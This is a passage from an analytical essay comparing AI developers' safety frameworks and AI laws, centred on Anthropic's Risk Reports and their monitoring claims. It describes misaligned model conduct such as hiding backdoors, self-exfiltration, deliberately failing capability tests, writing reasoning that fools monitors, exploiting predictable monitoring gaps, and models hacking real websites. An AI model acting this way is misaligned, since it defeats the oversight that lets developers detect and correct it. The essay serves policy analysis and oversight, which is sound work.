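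Only some of these reasons count against a numerical target. The ambiguity Anthropic describes concerns the trigger for safeguards. In unclear cases the company added safeguards anyway, and it could still have promised that they would pass a stated test. Competitors' refusal to pause is a reason to avoid any binding promise, whether verbal or numerical. The best reason to prefer an argued case is that testing is immature. A developer that does not know which measurement matters may well set a target for the wrong one.

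### What critics and GovAI made of it

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He thinks a policy rests on trust if it is built on flexibility and a "strong argument" and the company can rewrite it at any time. Other critics say Anthropic employees had assured them the policy would bind the company. They think a company has not really committed to pausing if it can drop the commitment when pausing would hurt its interests.

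Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but a report that called the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

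Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy after studying its details. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, so they had doubted that the company would ever pause. Using that escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot. Williams and Freund would rather see a company drop a promise openly than keep one it will not follow. They also value the Risk Reports because they cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic went ahead. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

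They also describe a change that suggests an argued case need not be a looser promise, since a company can commit itself to making one. In its old policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In version 3.0, it only recommends that the industry make a strong argument.

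### One chain of claims

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers misaligned models, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. The case on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code or copying itself out of the company, and then argues in eight claims that the risk is low. Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

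Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular situations. For most harms from internal use that it could reverse, the argument has four steps:

1. A model would have to attempt the harm many times.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic would detect at least one of them.
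4. After detecting one, it would be able to prevent the catastrophe.

The argument depends heavily on repeated attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt. It would catch at least one of 20 independent attempts about 88 percent of the time. But if the model needed only one attempt, it would usually succeed undetected. A model that knew which activity Anthropic did not monitor could also avoid detection by making all 20 attempts there.

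Anthropic's account of its monitoring gives critics something specific to examine. One of its monitors checks a 25 percent sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining records each week. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new vulnerabilities, although Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

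Mowshowitz doubts the third step because Anthropic has missed problems before. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

Much of the case also rests on Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. If models cannot hide serious misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose.

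Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. That reasoning had mistakenly influenced the models' rewards in some training episodes, including 5.1 percent of those for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent of those for Mythos 5. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Outsiders might never have learned this if the company had published only a target for detecting sabotage and a passing result.

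### Does the report quantify risk?

Anthropic says that its Risk Reports quantify risk. For misalignment, the August report has the structure of a calculation but few of the numbers. Anthropic divides the risk from its eight pathways into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

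It mostly fills in these terms with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has already seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Readers have to supply the numbers. For the second kind, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would prevent the harm. That leaves a 2 percent chance of misalignment causing harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. Another reader might assume 0.1 percent and 90 percent, which leaves 0.01 percent. Both accept the same claims, but their estimates differ by a factor of 200, and only the second would be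 within a limit of 1 percent.

Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Anthropic argues that its evidence would probably still support a rating of "very low", but chooses "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz objects that the total risk cannot be "very low", because Claim 8 rates one part of it, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low. He leans towards "medium".

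The section on novel biological weapons contains more numbers. As Mowshowitz reports them, Anthropic gives these ranges:

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor makes a well-resourced attempt | 1 to 10 percent |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1 to 10 percent |
| Somebody then releases it, deliberately or by accident, within a decade | 5 to 20 percent |

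Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each threat actor. Anthropic puts the high end of the overall risk at 1 in 50 per decade and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both figures are ten times the per-actor ones, which would fit an assumption of ten threat actors. Mowshowitz asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind, and that number matters as much here as the number of groups did in the worked example.

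Anthropic's risk estimates for novel weapons span a very wide range. Anthropic notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its high-end estimate for novel weapons is 0.2 percent per year, for an event that might be at least ten times as damaging. At ten times the damage, the expected yearly loss would be twice the COVID-19 figure at the high end of the range and 1/200 of that figure at the low end.

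These numbers still improve on adjectives, because critics can dispute each one. Mowshowitz thinks that large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that 5 to 20 percent is far too low for the chance of release, especially by accident. He also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much help AI provides. To use these figures to calculate a particular model's residual risk, Anthropic would need to estimate how much that model helps and how much of the help its classifiers block. Anthropic did not reach its overall verdict on biological risk, low but not negligible, by comparing a number with a stated tolerance.

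### What outside reviewers found

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments before the August report. The first review covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of a core claim. METR (2026) also reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, in both its 11 February version and a revision METR received on 3 March.

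METR was more critical of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D was very low. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had an earlier version of the section, with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

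That finding is more useful than a simple pass or fail because it shows that Anthropic needs a better argument. It does not mean the risk was high, since a badly supported conclusion can still be true. Members of the public could not have done the same review because they did not have the removed passages, and Anthropic redacted one whole appendix from the February report.

Anthropic commissioned outside reviews before its policy required them. The policy requires outside review only for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, a threshold Williams and Freund call a very high bar. In version 3.0, such a model had to be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic argues that wider review is not yet feasible because no well-established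 organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to be a customer.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic may be shaping its models to do well on its own alignment tests. This criticism is useful, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic developed it.

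Anthropic also missed a large gap in its safeguards when it assessed biological risk. From May 2025 until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on chats with contractors who gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz puts the number of people at roughly 50,000, and their traffic was labelled for internal use. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the biological risk at the time of its February report from very low to low. A jailbreak test might have missed the gap too, because testers would normally attack a system with its classifiers switched on. A reviewer who asked Anthropic to show that the classifiers covered every group of users could have found it.

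### Numbers without a preset pass mark

An argued case can contain many more numbers than Anthropic's does. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues use the effort red-teamers need to get past safeguards to model how much those safeguards would deter real attackers. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year start looking for dangerous help, and experts estimate how many would still be trying after a given time.

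| Time needed to get past the safeguards | People who persist that long |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 400 |
| 40 hours | 50 |
| 100 hours | 10 |

If red-teamers need 5 hours, the developer expects about 400 people to get the help. A better filter that raises the time to 40 hours cuts the number to 50, and banning accounts might slow attackers enough to cut it to 10. The developer then estimates how many of those people would go on to cause harm, and how much.

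A developer who makes an argued case doesn't have to decide beforehand whether a jailbreak must take 40 hours or 100. Forty hours might be enough for a model that gives little useful help, but far too few for one with expert knowledge. In their example, Clymer and colleagues combine an argued case with a risk tolerance. They set a limit only on the final estimate of harm, so how well the safeguards must perform depends on the rest of the argument.

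The developer can also rerun the calculation when circumstances change. If someone published a jailbreak that took ten minutes, the estimate could jump from 10 people to nearly 1,000. A fixed target of 100 hours would also reveal the failure, but not how much more harm to expect.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that frontier training runs should continue only if the developer has made a safety case. Developers would then have to make their argument before the model was finished, when they could still stop but had less evidence. Anthropic met a similar difficulty when it reviewed Model 2, an unreleased model, before allowing wide internal use. Mowshowitz reports that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's proposal would also do little to restrain a company that could approve its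 own safety case.

### When does an argued case fail?

A developer misses a numerical target when the result falls on the wrong side of the limit, as xAI did with its honesty limit. An argued case sets no such limit, so if critics refute one claim, the developer can find another argument, express less confidence or change the rating from "very low" to "low".

The flexibility of an argued case has some value when the evidence gets worse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident about Model 2 than in previous assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. A company with a fixed target score on those tests might have kept reporting the score after it no longer meant much. But Anthropic's policy did not require a delay in response to either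 the weaker evidence or the higher misalignment rating.

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic's argument to include firmer commitments. Anthropic writes that it should be able to prevent harm from backdoors that models might hide in code, and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". He asks the company to specify when they would be required and to make an if-then commitment. Anthropic could, for example, promise to restrict a model's internal access if the model hid sabotage from its monitors in more than a stated share of tests. Critics could still dispute the rest of the case, but if the model exceeded that share, Anthropic could not respond by rewriting its argument.

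Mowshowitz doubts that companies would keep such a promise when it seemed pointless to them. If a model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, he expects a leading developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better evidence to do so when a release is waiting, and should sometimes accept real losses to keep a rule they now think is mistaken.

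## Do laws and official codes require numbers?

The European Union's code for advanced AI and the AI safety laws of California and New York do not require a numerical effectiveness target for misuse safeguards. Illinois has a similar law that adds yearly audits. All of these would allow a developer to promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, although the EU code would also require measurable capability tiers and a written justification. The state laws penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to leave numbers out.

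### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a framework that defines how much risk is acceptable, and to proceed with a model only if the risk meets that standard. If the risk is too high, the signatory must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

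For weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria only if tiers are unsuitable.

The word "measurable" applies to the trigger. A framework could define a tier by a score of 60 percent on the Cybench hacking exercises, and would then need only "a high-level description" of the safeguards required at that score. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the Code requires something close to a KRI threshold but no KCI threshold. A template framework from METR, apparently written before the final Code, follows the same pattern. It describes its example hacking tier as a capability and treats the risk at such a tier as unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures".

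The Code's own standard for safeguards is verbal. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking. This wording is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". The Code lists techniques that offer "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as possible safeguards but does not require them.

Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", instead of ranges of percentages and euros. In the earlier worked example, the yearly risk was 1 percent with one set of safeguards and 4.3 percent with a weaker set, and a company could honestly call either risk "unlikely".

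The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. It doesn't specify the margin's size. One company might require safeguards that let through only a quarter of the help its estimates allow, while another might do no more than start preparing at a slightly lower test score.

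The Code is much more specific about theft of model weights. Signatories must protect against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code also specifies 256-bit encryption for stored weights and a check at least every six months on who has access. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code could have described a jailbreaker's skill, time and budget in the same way, but it leaves signatories to match the attackers in their own risk scenarios.

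#### What the regulator can see

A signatory that judges a risk acceptable must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include all relevant test results. The AI Office could challenge a weak argument even if the signatory had fully followed its own framework.

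The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and reports almost entirely unredacted, with an exception for national security laws. They must also describe their safeguards in detail on request.

Each important test must come with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. Five samples can reveal a careless grader, but they are too few to estimate a success rate well. If the model refused in all five, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To check a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the AI Office would have to use its right to request more samples and ask for about 3,000. Reading a long verbal justification also takes expert staff. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety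 unit to 100 people.

Signatories may not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore publish a failure rate that the company had preferred to describe in words.

Georgetown University's CSET points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk under the Code, but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it to suit a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also supports the tiers because companies commit to them beforehand. A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before it goes on the market. This protection is limited, because the company may later revise the framework to allow more risk if it records how and why,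 though it could not hide the change from the AI Office.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the pre-release review of whether those safeguards are adequate, and the use of third parties to test them.

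The law sets no minimum for any of the ten. A company that wrote "we deploy a model only if our safeguards sufficiently minimize catastrophic risk", and explained how it reaches that judgement, would have described its approach. The law's figures concern severity. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

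The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same list, but it requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A bare promise that safeguards will be sufficient might not meet that requirement, but a detailed account of a committee's procedure probably would, even without numbers. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules. The office could use that power to press for more precise frameworks, but the act does not require it to.

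Neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators considered third-party audits but left them out of the final act.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws. It mainly adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditors' access and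 on publishing the results.

A compliance audit is narrower than a safety audit. Akerman says the Illinois auditors determine whether developers adhere to their stated protocols. If a company's protocol has its chief executive decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, the auditor can confirm that the chief executive made that decision without judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside check of roughly this kind.

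### What could a prosecutor prove?

Suppose California's attorney general investigates two companies with similar models. One promised in its framework to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before any release. The other promised not to release a model if more than 1 in 1,000 misuse attempts succeed in a specified test. The table applies SB 53's wording to four possible findings.

| Finding | Promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk | Promise of at most 1 in 1,000 |
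|---|---|---|
| The company never assessed its safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| The test was run, and 1 in 250 attempts succeeded | Probably no breach, if the company judged that sufficient | Breach |
| The executive who approved the release privately thought the safeguards inadequate | Breach | No breach of the limit, if the model passed |
| Criminals used the model in an attack after release | Evidence of poor judgement, but not a breach in itself | No breach in itself, if the model had passed |

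The verbal promise is easier to enforce in the third case, because an email admitting that the safeguards were too weak would be strong evidence. If the company had told the public that the safeguards were sufficient, it might also have made a false statement. But the prosecutor needs the email to prove this, while the test result is enough in the second case.

Without such an email, a prosecutor could still argue that no reasonable company would have called the safeguards sufficient. That argument might succeed against a company whose model gave weapon instructions to anyone who asked. It would be much harder to win if the dispute were over whether safeguards should remove 95 or 98.5 percent of the model's help, because each side could find experts who agreed with it.

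Promises about procedure are easier to enforce than promises that depend on the word "sufficiently". OpenAI's framework commits it to identifying an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and writing a Safeguards Report, and an investigator could ask for both. OpenAI has not made the thresholds public, but it would have broken its framework if it had never set them. Very low thresholds would be an important finding but might not be a violation the investigator could prosecute.

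#### Honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists this exemption among the amendments. The exemption does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. New York's act has the same structure.

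If a company honestly believed its safeguards met the limit of 1 in 1,000 and later found that they did not, it would not have lied, but it could still have failed to comply with its framework. A company with a verbal standard runs less risk of this, because honestly and reasonably believing that its safeguards were sufficient comes close to complying.

xAI's old honesty limit shows the difference. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 although the model missed the limit, but California had not yet enacted the law. If the same thing happened now with a model large enough to be covered, the attorney general could make most of the case by quoting two documents. xAI's explanation that the model was meant for coding might at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

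### Does liability discourage numbers?

A developer that is liable for breaking its framework takes on more legal risk with a precise promise than with a vague one, even when its safeguards are good. In the earlier calculation, a safeguard with half the permitted failure rate had only a 22 percent chance of passing a test that allowed no successful attempts. A lawyer who saw that calculation would advise the company to allow a few failures in the test, promise a much looser figure, or promise no figure.

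The modest penalties weaken the incentive to comply. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins give the same figures for Illinois. An earlier version of the California bill set the maximum at $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million. The California law does not specify whether a model that misses its target for six months commits one violation or many. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could cost a company more than the fine.

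A developer can avoid missing a numerical target by changing it. California and New York both allow a company to modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected its next model to exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000 could raise the limit to 1 in 100 before the release. Readers would at least see the change and could question its timing. If the framework only said "sufficient" and the company changed what it meant by the word, it might have no modification to publish.

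The history of the frameworks gives only weak evidence that liability has shaped their wording. OpenAI wrote "sufficiently minimize" into its current framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, so the law cannot explain that phrase. xAI kept both of its numerical limits when it reissued its framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, although a company trying to limit its liability would be expected to remove them. It dropped them six months later, perhaps out of legal caution, but perhaps because critics thought they measured the wrong things.

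Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is just as ambiguous, because the reasons the company gave could explain it without any fear of liability. Whatever the motive, the rewrite reduced what a prosecutor could enforce. Anthropic's safety standard is now a recommendation to the industry, and a company does not break its framework by falling short of one. Similarly, a company can keep a promise to "strongly consider pausing" by considering a pause and then carrying on.

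Legislators could remove much of the incentive to stay vague by requiring every large developer to publish a numerical target, since a framework without one would then be a violation too. They could also excuse a company that misses its target in an honest test, if it reports the result promptly and fixes the safeguards. Both changes would need rules on how to run the test, or companies would look for the easiest one.

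### What risk management standards require

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford memo that compares five AI companies' frameworks with international standards. They find that several high-risk industries tend to rely on quantitative thresholds, while the AI frameworks mostly describe catastrophic situations in words. The frameworks also rarely explain how a capability threshold relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes a similar point about implicit risk thresholds.

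In their memo, Ziosi and colleagues leave room for qualitative thresholds as well as numerical ones. They recommend that future standards require developers to justify their thresholds, connect them to severity and likelihood, and explain why they chose a qualitative or quantitative approach. They also recommend that developers report how they determine that safeguards are sufficient, and they credit OpenAI with being unusually explicit about this. Their acceptance of qualitative thresholds is notable because three of the 23 authors work at SaferAI, which favours numerical targets.

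The general standards examined allow the same discretion. Under ISO/IEC 23894, which applies risk management to AI, an organisation should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, but it chooses the method and the acceptable level itself. Aviation's figure comes from rules for a single industry with decades of flight experience.

Such standards could still bring numbers into AI law. California and New York already require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body agreed on a maximum jailbreak success rate and a way to test it, each of these developers would have to publicly address that figure. A developer could decline to adopt it but would have to explain its approach. If the developer wrote the figure into its framework, the attorney general could enforce it. The EU Code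 requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for estimating risk, so better quantitative methods could raise expectations there too, although the Code would still permit developers to answer in words.
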